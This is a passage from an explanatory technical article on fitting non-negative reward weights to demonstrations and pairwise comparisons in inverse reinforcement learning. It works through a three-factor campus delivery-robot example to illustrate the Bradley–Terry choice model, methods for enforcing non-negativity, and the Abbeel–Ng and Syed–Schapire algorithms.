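# Fitting non-negative reward weights to demonstrations and comparisons

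## Rewards as weighted sums, and the evidence used to fit the weights

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical score called the reward. Designers often write the reward function, the rule that assigns this score, as a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities that matter for success, such as progress, safety and energy use. They usually know which quantities matter long before they know how much weight to give each one. Methods for finding the weights fit them to recordings of what people do or to people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. Many of these methods also keep every weight at zero or above, so that more of a good thing never lowers the reward.

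### Decision processes, policies and discounting

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi define in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a robot that carries parcels across a university campus, the state might include the robot's position, its battery charge and the positions of nearby pedestrians. The actions are the moves available to the robot. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

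A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Rewards are summed over time because an action also affects later rewards; a shortcut now may lead into a crowd a minute later. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach from each state.

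### Why a policy's value is w·μ

Suppose there are k reward factors, each a measurable quantity that counts towards the reward. Most papers call them features. Write φ(s, a) for the list of their values when the robot takes action a in state s, and w for the list of weights. The reward is then

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a) = w·φ(s, a).

In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) scale every factor to between 0 and 1. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the reward is a weighted average of the factors and so also lies between 0 and 1.

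Putting this reward into the definition of a policy's value gives

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t)] = w·μ(π),

where π is the policy, E is the average over chance and the sum runs over time steps t. The middle step works because the weights are the same at every moment and in every possible run, so they come out of both the sum and the average. What remains, μ(π), is a list of k numbers: the expected discounted total of each factor under the policy. These are the policy's factor totals. Gammelli and colleagues call them feature expectations, while Arora and Doshi speak of expected feature counts.

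The factor totals do not depend on the weights. An engineer can simulate a policy once, record its totals and then compute its value under any weights with k multiplications. Two policies with equal totals have equal value whatever the weights are, even if they look quite different on the ground. The totals are also easy to estimate from recorded behaviour. Given N recorded runs, one adds up the discounted factor values along each run and averages the results:

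μ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γ^t φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾).

A weighted sum lets good performance on one factor make up for poor performance on another, so a robot may in principle accept near misses in exchange for progress. A designer who considers some near misses unacceptable, however much progress they bring, has to forbid them separately. The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, though, because the factors can be any function of the situation. A factor for clearance from people could rise steeply over the first metre and stay flat beyond the second, and the reward would still be linear in the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form on these grounds, following an argument by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They add that people can read a short list of weights, and that their method for finding the weights makes geometric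 sense only when the reward is linear.

### A delivery robot with three factors

Suppose the campus robot has three reward factors: progress, clearance from people and energy saved. It can take one of three routes. Route A goes straight through a busy square, route B keeps well away from people but climbs a hill, and route C is slower than A but uses little energy. Since discounted sums can grow large, the totals below use a common scale from 0 to 1. The true weights are 0.3 for progress, 0.5 for clearance and 0.2 for energy saved. They represent what the robot's users want, and its designers do not know them.

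| Route | Progress | Clearance | Energy saved | Value under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 |

For route B the sum is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66, the highest of the three. But each route is best under some reasonable set of weights. A designer with no strong opinion might weight all three factors equally, and then C comes first with 0.63, against 0.57 for both A and B. A designer in a hurry might choose (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which puts A first with 0.70.

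Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every value by that number and doesn't change the order of the routes. Shi and Knox therefore treat only the direction of the weight vector as meaningful. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one is a convenient way to fix the vector's scale. The set of such vectors is called the simplex, and it contains the robot's true weights.

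Each weight depends on the units of its factor. Suppose an engineer changes the clearance sensor's scale so that every reading halves. The clearance totals become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.25, and the weight on clearance must double from 0.5 to 1.0 to keep the values the same. With the old weights, the values are 0.44 for A, 0.435 for B and 0.465 for C. The safest route, B, drops from first place to last because the scale changed and the weight did not.

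Doubling the clearance weight restores the ranking, but the new weights sum to 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 to return to the simplex gives roughly (0.20, 0.67, 0.13). Clearance now seems to account for two thirds of the reward instead of half, although the preferences behind the two lists are identical. A weight can be interpreted only once the units of its factor are fixed. Shi and Knox's examples include trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars. The ratio of those two weights is an exchange rate between time and money, and switching from seconds to minutes multiplies the weight on duration by sixty. They restrict weights to zero or above because they assume that larger factor values are better, which is why the robot's third factor is energy saved rather than energy used.

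### Why people fit weights instead of setting them

Hand-set weights are sometimes good enough. Arora and Doshi grant that a roughly specified reward produces the expected behaviour in many domains. Their example of a harder case is a car joining a congested motorway. A designer might award +1 when the merging car's speed gets closer to that of the traffic and −1 when the difference grows. This reward leaves out the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and each addition brings another weight to balance against the rest. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use driving as their example of a task whose desired qualities are easier to list than to trade off.

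In such cases, designers tend to guess the weights, train, watch the results and adjust. According to Shi and Knox, even experienced practitioners do this, and they still end up with redundant terms and with rewards that rank behaviours differently from people. Tuning a reward until one learning algorithm behaves well may also produce weights that suit that algorithm but don't reflect the task accurately.

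Fitting lets people supply examples instead of choosing the weights themselves. The approach has worked on tasks with far more than three factors. Arora and Doshi describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward with 24 features, whose weights researchers had inferred from an expert pilot's flights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. That is too many parameters for anyone to inspect as a list of weights, but the trade-offs still involve familiar factors such as traffic, distance, hills and safety.

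Recovering an expert's reward can be more useful than copying the expert's actions, because the reward also applies in situations the expert never faced. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who crosses a city quickly. A program that copies the driver learns to turn right at a certain junction, but this doesn't help it at junctions the driver never visited. If it recovers the reward instead, it can learn that the driver prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference anywhere. This advantage depends on which factors the reward includes, since no choice of weights can capture a preference for higher speed limits if speed limits aren't among them.

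### Demonstrations and comparisons

A reward function cannot be used to check its own weights. With equal weights, the robot takes route C because C has the highest reward under those weights. Correcting the weights requires an extrinsic signal, meaning evidence from outside the reward function about what the weights should be. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "extrinsic reward" means reward for the task itself, as opposed to a bonus for curiosity.) Most work on fitting weights uses two kinds of extrinsic signal, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person or other expert took in them. A comparison is a judgement that one outcome, trajectory or response is better than another.

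Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Researchers usually trace it to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function, whereas IRL takes a decision process whose reward is missing, together with the observed behaviour of an expert who acts optimally, and seeks the reward function that the expert is optimising. Ng and Russell treated an easier case, in which the observer knows the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in situations that never came up, and a realistic case, in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

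They had two uses in mind, according to Rawat and Rust. One was scientific, since reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and their rewards can't be observed directly. The other was practical, since an engineer could use the inferred reward to build an agent that does the task well.

For a weighted sum, the IRL problem becomes a search for weights that satisfy

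w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π,

where π_E is the expert's policy. In words, no other policy may score higher than the expert's under the inferred weights. Ng and Russell saw at once that many reward functions can pass this test, including the useless one with every weight at zero.

Demonstrations can also be a laborious way to express a wish, because IRL in its basic form assumes that people act to obtain the reward directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning, who could say so in a sentence but would have to get up and make the coffee several days in a row to demonstrate it. Most people can't demonstrate some tasks at all, such as flying a helicopter upside down, though they may be able to recognize when it is done well.

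Comparisons are easier for a person to provide than demonstrations. Someone who could not steer the delivery robot can still say which of two routes is better, even if neither route exists. Shi and Knox build such hypothetical pairs from scratch, like "would you rather" questions, and choose each pair to narrow down the weights as much as possible. However, a single answer provides little information, because it shows which side of a line the weights fall on but not how far they are from it.

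Demonstrations and comparisons can both be used to fit the same weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat a person's values as the components of a reward and the person's priorities among them as the weights, and they adapt algorithms for both kinds of data to learn the weights. They also learn the components, because a label such as "safety" does not specify a formula. One of their two simulated tests concerns route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The values there are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the safe roads are also the cheap ones, a driver's choice of a safe road is poor evidence that the driver values safety.

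People's judgements are also inconsistent. They hesitate between similar options and sometimes contradict themselves, so a method that took every answer as a strict fact about the weights could soon find that no weights fit. The common remedy is a formula for the chance of each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a positive strength and sets the chance that the first option wins at its share of the two strengths combined. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites their paper together with Arpad Elo's book on chess ratings, which rest on much the same idea. To apply the model to rewards, one takes the strength of an option to be the exponential of β times its reward. The chance that a person prefers x to y is then

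P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(x) − R(y)])),

where R(x) is the total reward of option x, so that for routes the difference in brackets equals w·(μ_x − μ_y). The number β measures choice sharpness, or how strongly choices follow differences in reward. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss. As β grows, the person picks the better option more and more reliably.

Route B's reward is 0.17 higher than A's and 0.07 higher than C's. With β = 10, a person who holds the true weights prefers B to A about 85% of the time and B to C about 67% of the time. With β = 1, these rates fall to 54% and 52%, so the person is nearly indifferent. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

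The log-odds in this model equal β times the difference in reward. Rawat and Rust give an equation of the same form for demonstrations. In the choice models that economists and IRL researchers share, the log-odds of taking one action over another equal the difference between the two actions' long-run values, in suitable units. Picking a route and ranking two routes can therefore both count as noisy choices, with the weights affecting the odds through differences in totals.

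## What requiring non-negative weights does, and how it is enforced

The IRL inequalities and the Bradley–Terry formula both allow negative weights. With odd enough data, a fit can return a negative weight on clearance from people, and a robot that maximizes that reward will steer towards them. Requiring every weight to be zero or above rules this out before anyone collects data.

### An assumption about signs

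Requiring w_i ≥ 0 means assuming that, other things being equal, more of factor i never makes an outcome worse. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, describe this as assuming that the designer has given each feature the right "sign". The constraint fixes only the direction of each factor's effect, so clearance may still count ten times as much as progress or a tenth as much.

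Suppose an operator steers the delivery robot so that it brushes past people in the busy square. This run matches route A on progress (0.9) and energy saved (0.6), but its clearance is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Route A's value is higher by 0.1 × w₂, where w₂ is the weight on clearance, so the operator's run can score higher only if w₂ is negative. A fit that allows negative weights may return a negative w₂. With non-negative weights, the closest fit sets w₂ to zero, which makes the two runs tie, and treats the operator's preference as noise.

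Syed and Schapire tried a more extreme case in a driving simulator. Their "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches the expert's factor totals, collided at the same rate. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, which plans for the worst case over non-negative weights, drove at medium speed and had no collisions. Nothing in the demonstrations favored good driving, so it came from the signs the researchers had chosen.

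The same constraint makes some preferences impossible to express. A nervous pedestrian may want the robot to move slowly even when its clearance and energy use stay the same. That person's weight on progress is negative, but a non-negative fit can go no lower than zero, which represents indifference. If everyone felt this way, the designer could reverse the factor's sign, but neither sign suits everyone when some people prefer a fast robot and others a slow one.

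One repair is to add the negative of each factor as a new factor. Syed and Schapire replace the list (f₁, …, f_k) with (f₁, …, f_k, −f₁, …, −f_k, 0). A weight of −0.2 on progress becomes a weight of 0.2 on negated progress. The constant 0 takes any weight left over when the weights must sum to one. The robot now has seven weights instead of three, and some of them are hard to interpret because only the difference within each pair affects the reward. For example, weights of 0.5 on progress and 0.3 on its negative give the same reward as 0.2 on progress and 0 on its negative.

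Adding negated factors also removes the protection that non-negative weights provide. With negated clearance included, a fit can again reward the robot for hitting people. In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, adding the negation of every factor removes any guaranteed advantage over the expert, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert. They suggest including both versions of a factor when its relation to the reward is uncertain. If only progress is uncertain, the robot needs one extra weight, for a total of four.

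### Which policies non-negative weights can select

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every factor and better on at least one. A policy is undominated, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy dominates it, and the totals of all such policies make up the Pareto front. Routes A, B and C are all undominated because each is the best of the three on one factor.

If π′ dominates π and the weights are non-negative, every term in the sum w·[μ(π′) − μ(π)] is zero or positive. If every weight is strictly positive, the sum is too, so a policy that is best under such weights must be undominated. If a weight is zero, a dominated policy can tie for best. For example, with no weight on clearance, the operator's run through the square ties with route A, although A dominates it, and a planner might choose either.

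The converse depends on whether the robot may choose at random. Suppose there is a fourth route, D, with totals of 0.65 for progress, 0.50 for clearance and 0.40 for energy saved. None of the other three routes dominates it. But a robot that tosses a fair coin between A and B gets average totals of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 higher than D's. Under any non-negative weights that sum to one, the coin toss is therefore worth 0.05 more than D, so at least one of A and B beats D by 0.05 or more, and D is never the best route.

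This matters for fitting because someone might well prefer D's compromise and take that route every day. A fit that allows negative weights can make D the best route, for instance by giving every factor a weight of −1, but only because D has the lowest total of the four. A robot trained on that reward would look for routes that score badly on every factor.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that if policies may randomize, those that are best for some strictly positive weights are exactly the undominated ones. If zero weights are allowed, the set also includes policies that no alternative can beat on every factor at once. If policies must be deterministic, the weights may miss some undominated policies, as they miss D.

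The proof relies on the shape of the set of achievable totals. With randomization, this set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that each corner comes from a deterministic policy and that policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. They study long-run average costs, but *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) gives the polytope result for discounted totals too. The flat faces matter because they ensure that every undominated point is best for some strictly positive weights, a fact that Lin, He and colleagues (2025) use in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*. This can fail for a round set. In a disc of radius one, the point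 (1, 0) is undominated, but it is best only when the second weight is zero.

A mixture of two corners is best only when the corners tie. Under the weights (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), routes A and B are both worth 0.61 and C is worth 0.595, so any mixture of A and B is optimal. The weights do not determine how often the robot should take each one, which Qiu and colleagues consider a drawback of weighted sums. However, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that some deterministic policy is always among the best, so a robot with known weights never needs to randomize.

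### Ways to keep the weights non-negative

Let J(w) measure how well the weights w explain the data, with higher values meaning a better fit. A common choice is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answers. Let g_i be the slope of J with respect to w_i, and η the step size. If J never curves upwards and the permitted weights form a convex set, the problem is convex and every local maximum is a global one. The simplex and the set of all non-negative weight vectors are both convex. Requiring non-negative weights therefore keeps a convex problem convex, although some ways of enforcing the requirement cause problems.

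| Method | Rule | Exact zeros? | Does a convex problem stay convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Take a step, then move to the nearest permitted point | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative update | w_i ← w_i·exp(η g_i)/Z | Only in the limit | Yes |
| Softmax | w_i = exp(θ_i)/Σ_j exp(θ_j) | No | No |
| Softplus | w_i = log(1 + exp(θ_i)) | No | Not in general |
| Squares | w_i = z_i² | Yes | No |
| Solver | Add w_i ≥ 0 as linear constraints | Yes, up to rounding | Yes |

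These rules can respond very differently to a single answer. Suppose the robot's weights start at one third each and a user with β = 10 prefers route B to route A. The two routes tie under equal weights, so the model gives this answer a probability of one half. The gradient of the log-likelihood is β(1 − ½)(μ_B − μ_A), or (−2, 3.5, −1.5). An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.2 moves the weights to (−0.067, 1.033, 0.033), which is outside the simplex.

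Projection moves this point to the nearest one on the simplex. *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) gives the formula max(s_i − τ, 0), where s is the point to project and τ is the number that makes the results sum to one. Here τ is 0.033 and the new weights are (0, 1, 0). Subtracting τ has reduced even the small positive weight on energy saved to zero. A later step can make both zero weights positive again. For convex quadratic problems, *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) guarantees that projected steps reach the global optimum if the step size is small enough.

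The multiplicative update gives (0.196, 0.588, 0.216) for the same answer and step size. It multiplies each weight by a positive number and then divides by Z, the sum of the results, so no weight can change sign and the total stays at one. Syed and Schapire's algorithm uses an update of this kind. A weight that should be zero shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and a weight that starts at zero stays there whatever the data.

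With softmax, the optimizer adjusts unrestricted numbers θ_i and a formula turns them into weights. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) points out that the formula never produces an exact zero. The formula also destroys convexity. With two factors, the first weight is an S-shaped function of θ₁ − θ₂, so even a straight-line J becomes S-shaped in θ. The usual drawback is slow progress, because the slope for θ_i contains w_i as a multiplier and a weight that has fallen to 0.001 barely responds to new evidence. In the robot example, the same answer and step size move the weights only to (0.288, 0.415, 0.297).

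Softplus treats each weight separately and leaves the sum free. It has the same difficulty near zero, because its slope is 1 − exp(−w_i), which is roughly w_i when the weight is small. Neither formula creates false peaks at finite θ if J was already concave. But when the best weight is exactly zero, θ_i drifts towards minus infinity, and the analyst has to decide which small weights to treat as zero.

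Setting each weight to the square of an unrestricted number z_i avoids that difficulty, since z_i = 0 gives a weight of exactly zero. If the weights sum to one, z lies on a sphere. Li, McKenzie and Yin (2021), in *From the simplex to the sphere*, show that if the original problem is convex, any point on the sphere that passes both the slope and curvature tests is a global optimum, even though the new problem is generally not convex. The slope test alone is not enough. At z = (1, 0, 0), the slope along the sphere is zero however strongly the data favour the other two factors, so an optimizer that follows only the slope never leaves that point. *Hadamard-Riemannian Optimization for Margin-Variance Ensemble* (2025) states that the slope conditions on the simplex and the sphere are equivalent, but z = (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample. Kumar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Reparameterizations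 of Functions on Simplicial Product Spaces*, also need the curvature test to recover a valid solution on the simplex. They extend the method from squares to other functions that equal zero at zero and curve upwards everywhere, such as cosh θ − 1. Softplus doesn't qualify because it is never zero.

For small problems, a general-purpose solver is often the simplest choice. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates IRL with linear features as a convex quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), and requiring non-negative weights adds one inequality per factor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) program a related formulation by Ng and Russell in CVXPY, a Python package for stating such problems in near-mathematical notation. They fit a separate reward to each state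 and mention that a user who knows the rewards are non-negative can raise the lower bound to zero. On a 16-by-16 grid, with both positive and negative rewards allowed, the solver took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered rewards chose the correct action in 94% of states. Interior-point solvers approach the boundary from inside, so they may return a value such as 10⁻⁹ instead of zero. According to Li and colleagues, they also become impractical when there are very many weights.

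### Why weights of exactly zero are common

At a maximum of J over non-negative weights,

g_i = 0 where w_i > 0, and g_i ≤ 0 where w_i = 0.

At the best fit, every positive weight has zero slope, because otherwise raising or lowering it slightly would improve the fit. A weight at zero can only go up, so its slope must be zero or negative. When J is concave, any point that meets these conditions is a global maximum. On the simplex, raising one weight means lowering another, so the positive weights must all have the same slope λ, and the weights at zero must have slopes no higher than λ. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which Li and colleagues write out for minimization.

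The conditions explain why zeros appear so often. Suppose the nervous pedestrian's answers fit best with a weight of −0.2 on progress. The fit gets steadily worse as the weight rises from −0.2, so the best permitted value is zero. The same would happen if the best fit were at −0.01 or −3. Many different data sets therefore give a weight of exactly zero, whereas a particular positive weight results only from data that fit best at exactly that value. The other weights also shift to compensate for the missing negative weight, so they may be wrong too.

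A fitted weight of zero can mean that people don't care about the factor. If the true weight is zero and the others are well above zero, random error makes the unconstrained estimate negative in about half of all large samples, and the non-negative fit then returns exactly zero. In the other half, it returns a small positive weight that is also due to random error.

A factor that matters a lot can also get a weight of zero if another factor carries the same information. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth factor, distance to the nearest person, and it equals clearance on every recorded route. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. A solver that moves from corner to corner may put 0.5 on one and 0 on the other. Gradient methods that start with equal weights give each 0.25, because the two slopes are always the same. The solver's zero depends on the algorithm and is not evidence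 about people's preferences.

The third possibility is that the engineer assumed the wrong sign for a factor. If the engineer enters energy used instead of energy saved, the correct weight is negative and the fit returns zero. The robot then ignores energy, even though its users care about it.

The slope at zero helps distinguish these cases. A slope well below zero (or below λ, on the simplex) suggests a wrong sign, which the engineer can check by refitting with the factor negated. If the slope is close to zero, the factor may be irrelevant or redundant. Refitting without the factors that resemble it should show which, since a redundant factor will then get a positive weight.

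### Normalization and choice sharpness

Requiring the weights to sum to one removes the all-zero solution that Ng and Russell noticed. When the evidence consists of inequalities such as w·μ(π_E) ≥ w·μ(π), with no allowance for noise, normalization loses no generality because only the direction of w matters. But it changes any quantity measured in units of reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) normalizes rewards this way and warns that an allowance for suboptimal behaviour must be rescaled with them.

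Normalization also makes a popular way of simplifying rewards ineffective. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes small rewards to zero, or all of them if the penalty is strong enough. The absolute values of non-negative weights that sum to one always sum to one, so the penalty is constant on the simplex and has no effect.

When choices are noisy, the scale of the weights does matter, because the choice probabilities depend on the product βw. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) allows for weights on the simplex alongside a separate sharpness parameter, β. Weights on the simplex sum to one, so β alone sets the scale. If an analyst also fixes β at a convenient value, the scale can no longer be fitted to the data.

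In the delivery robot example, suppose a user with true weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and β = 10 compares each pair of routes many thousands of times. As before, the user prefers B to A in 85% of answers and B to C in 67%; the user also prefers C to A in 73%. An analyst who sets β to 10 recovers the true weights. An analyst who leaves β at 1 gets (0, 1, 0), because under normalized weights B's reward can exceed A's by at most 0.7, which limits the predicted preference for B to 67%. Putting all the weight on clearance brings the model as close as possible to the user's strong preferences. Progress and energy saved get zero weight although the user cares about both, and more data from the same routes will not change that. If the analyst drops the sign constraint but keeps β = 1, the model fits the answers perfectly with weights of about (−1.22, 1.88, 0.35), but the negative first weight makes the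 user appear to dislike progress.

At (0, 1, 0), with one average answer per pair, the common slope λ is about 0.20. Because λ is positive, increasing all the weights together would improve the fit, which means β is too low. It is safer to fit the products u_i = βw_i, requiring only that they be non-negative. Their sum is then the estimate of β, and dividing each product by that sum gives the weights. For this user, answers about enough different routes would lead to u = (3, 5, 2), hence β = 10 and the weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The three routes A, B and C are too few for this, because several combinations of β and weights predict the same answers about them.

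## Weights from demonstrations: matching the expert and planning for the worst case

Suppose an expert drives the delivery robot and always takes route B. If the expert is choosing the best route, the weights must give B at least as high a value as A and C. About a third of the simplex meets this condition, including the true weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the vector (0, 1, 0), which ignores progress and energy. A method that returns a single weight vector needs another rule for choosing among these candidates, unless its purpose is only to find a good policy.

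### The margin rule

Ng and Russell's rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is to pick the reward that separates the expert's behaviour most clearly from the alternatives. In their easier case, with the expert's whole policy known, the reward is an unknown number R(s) for each state. Zhu and colleagues write this case out in matrix form. Let P_E hold the chances of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's actions, and let P_a hold the same chances under some other action a. The values v of the expert's policy satisfy v = R + γP_E v, so v = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if no single departure from it leads to states of higher value:

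(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Every one of these inequalities is linear in R. Among the rewards that satisfy them, Ng and Russell maximize

Σ_s [expected next value after the expert's action − expected next value after the best other action] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|.

The first sum is the margin. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that favours rewards of zero in most states. The program also needs an upper limit on |R(s)|, because otherwise scaling up the rewards could increase the objective without limit. If the reward is a weighted sum of factors, substituting w·φ(s) for R(s) keeps the problem linear, with k unknown weights instead of one unknown per state. For tasks with too many states to list, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the usual changes: sample some of the constraints, penalize violations instead of forbidding them, and bound the weights.

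Because of the term for the "best other action", the objective contains a maximum. Zhu and colleagues remove it by adding one variable per state and one linear inequality per alternative action, which gives a form that standard software accepts. Their 16-by-16 grid, with five actions, needs 2,560 inequalities. The reward recovered there gave the correct action in 94% of states, but its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. A reward can therefore reproduce nearly all of an expert's choices and still differ visibly from the expert's own reward.

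Real demonstrations may also contradict each other. An animal may head for one goal and then another, and it may be that only a useless reward, such as zero everywhere, makes all of its moves optimal. Zhu and colleagues split a recording of such behavior into stretches, fit a separate reward to each, and require optimality only among the states visited in that stretch. They test this on a simulated snake that chases a target around a 48-by-48 grid, and assume the analyst knows when the target moved.

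For the expert who always takes route B, the margin is the gap between B and the better of the other two routes. On the simplex, the weights (0, 1, 0) give the largest margin, with B beating C by 0.4. If the weights may be negative and the weight vector has length at most one, the largest margin is 0.65, at about (−0.15, 0.62, −0.77). That reward penalizes both progress and saving energy. Both weight vectors make B the best route, but the margin rule chose them from among weights that explain the expert's choice equally well. The expert has given no sign of disliking progress or even of being indifferent to it.

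### Matching the expert's totals

An engineer who only wants the robot to perform as well as the expert can leave the tie unbroken. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rests on a short argument. If a policy's factor totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every weight vector of length at most one, which includes the whole simplex. Here ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The policy is therefore worth nearly as much as the expert's whatever the true weights are, and nobody has to find them.

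Abbeel and Ng's projection method searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and record its totals as μ̄.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the current totals to the expert's.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ and compute its totals μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance between μ̄ and μ_E is at most ε.

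The final μ̄ is a weighted average of the totals of the policies found along the way. To match it on average, the robot picks one of those policies at random at the start of each run, using the averaging weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. Abbeel and Ng also describe a maximum-margin version, whose second step chooses the reward weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points, can solve this step. The blog post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the step as training a classifier to tell the expert apart from every strategy found so far, and notes that the resulting "reward" need not be the actual one.

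These weights may have little to do with what anyone wants, as the robot example shows. Suppose the recordings come from a clumsy expert whose totals are 0.5 for progress, 0.4 for clearance and 0.3 for energy saved, all worse than route C's. If the method starts from route A, its first weight vector is (−0.4, 0.2, −0.3). The two negative weights mean only that route A makes more progress and saves more energy than the expert did, and that the next policy should do less of both.

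Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on five driving styles in a simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and they then chose a policy by inspection. For all five styles, the learned policy resembled the demonstration. For the "nice" driver, who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the chosen policy came from a reward with a weight of −0.077 on collisions and 0.032 on the right lane. For the "nasty" driver, who tried to hit other cars, the weight on collisions was +0.234. These signs make sense, but Abbeel and Ng note that their theory gives no guarantee about any set of weights. *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023) likewise proves that a related method reaches the expert's reward values after finitely many iterations.

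Matching has a drawback when the expert is poor. Under the true weights, the clumsy expert's driving is worth 0.41, and route B is worth 0.66. The robot can drive as slowly and waste as much energy as the expert does, so the projection method will find a policy worth about 0.41 and stop.

### A game over policies and weights

Syed and Schapire replace matching with a game. The engineer picks a mixture of policies, ψ, and an imaginary opponent then picks the non-negative weights under which ψ compares worst with the expert. The engineer's best result is

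v* = max over ψ of min over w in the simplex of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of the gains over the expert on the separate factors. Once ψ is fixed, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the factor with the smallest gain. So v* is the largest gain that a mixture can achieve on every factor at once.

Copying the expert gives a gain of zero, which suggests that v* ≥ 0, but this needs a proof because the game allows only mixtures of deterministic policies and the expert may act at random within a run. Syed and Schapire use von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the value stays the same if the opponent moves first. The engineer then knows the reward w·φ before choosing a policy. Every known reward has an optimal deterministic policy, which does at least as well as the expert. Since this holds for every w, v* ≥ 0. It is strictly positive whenever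 some mixture beats the expert on all factors.

Against the clumsy expert, the three routes have these gains:

| Policy | Progress | Clearance | Energy saved | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 41% A, 49% B, 10% C | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |

Setting the three gains equal and requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives the mixture. The opponent's best weights are (0.469, 0.347, 0.184). Each route gains 0.173 over the expert under these weights, so no mixture can gain more, which confirms that the mixture in the table is the best one.

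### The algorithm and its guarantee

With three routes, this takes a few lines of algebra. A real decision process may have more deterministic policies than anyone could list, so Syed and Schapire approach the solution in rounds. Their algorithm assumes that every factor lies between −1 and 1:

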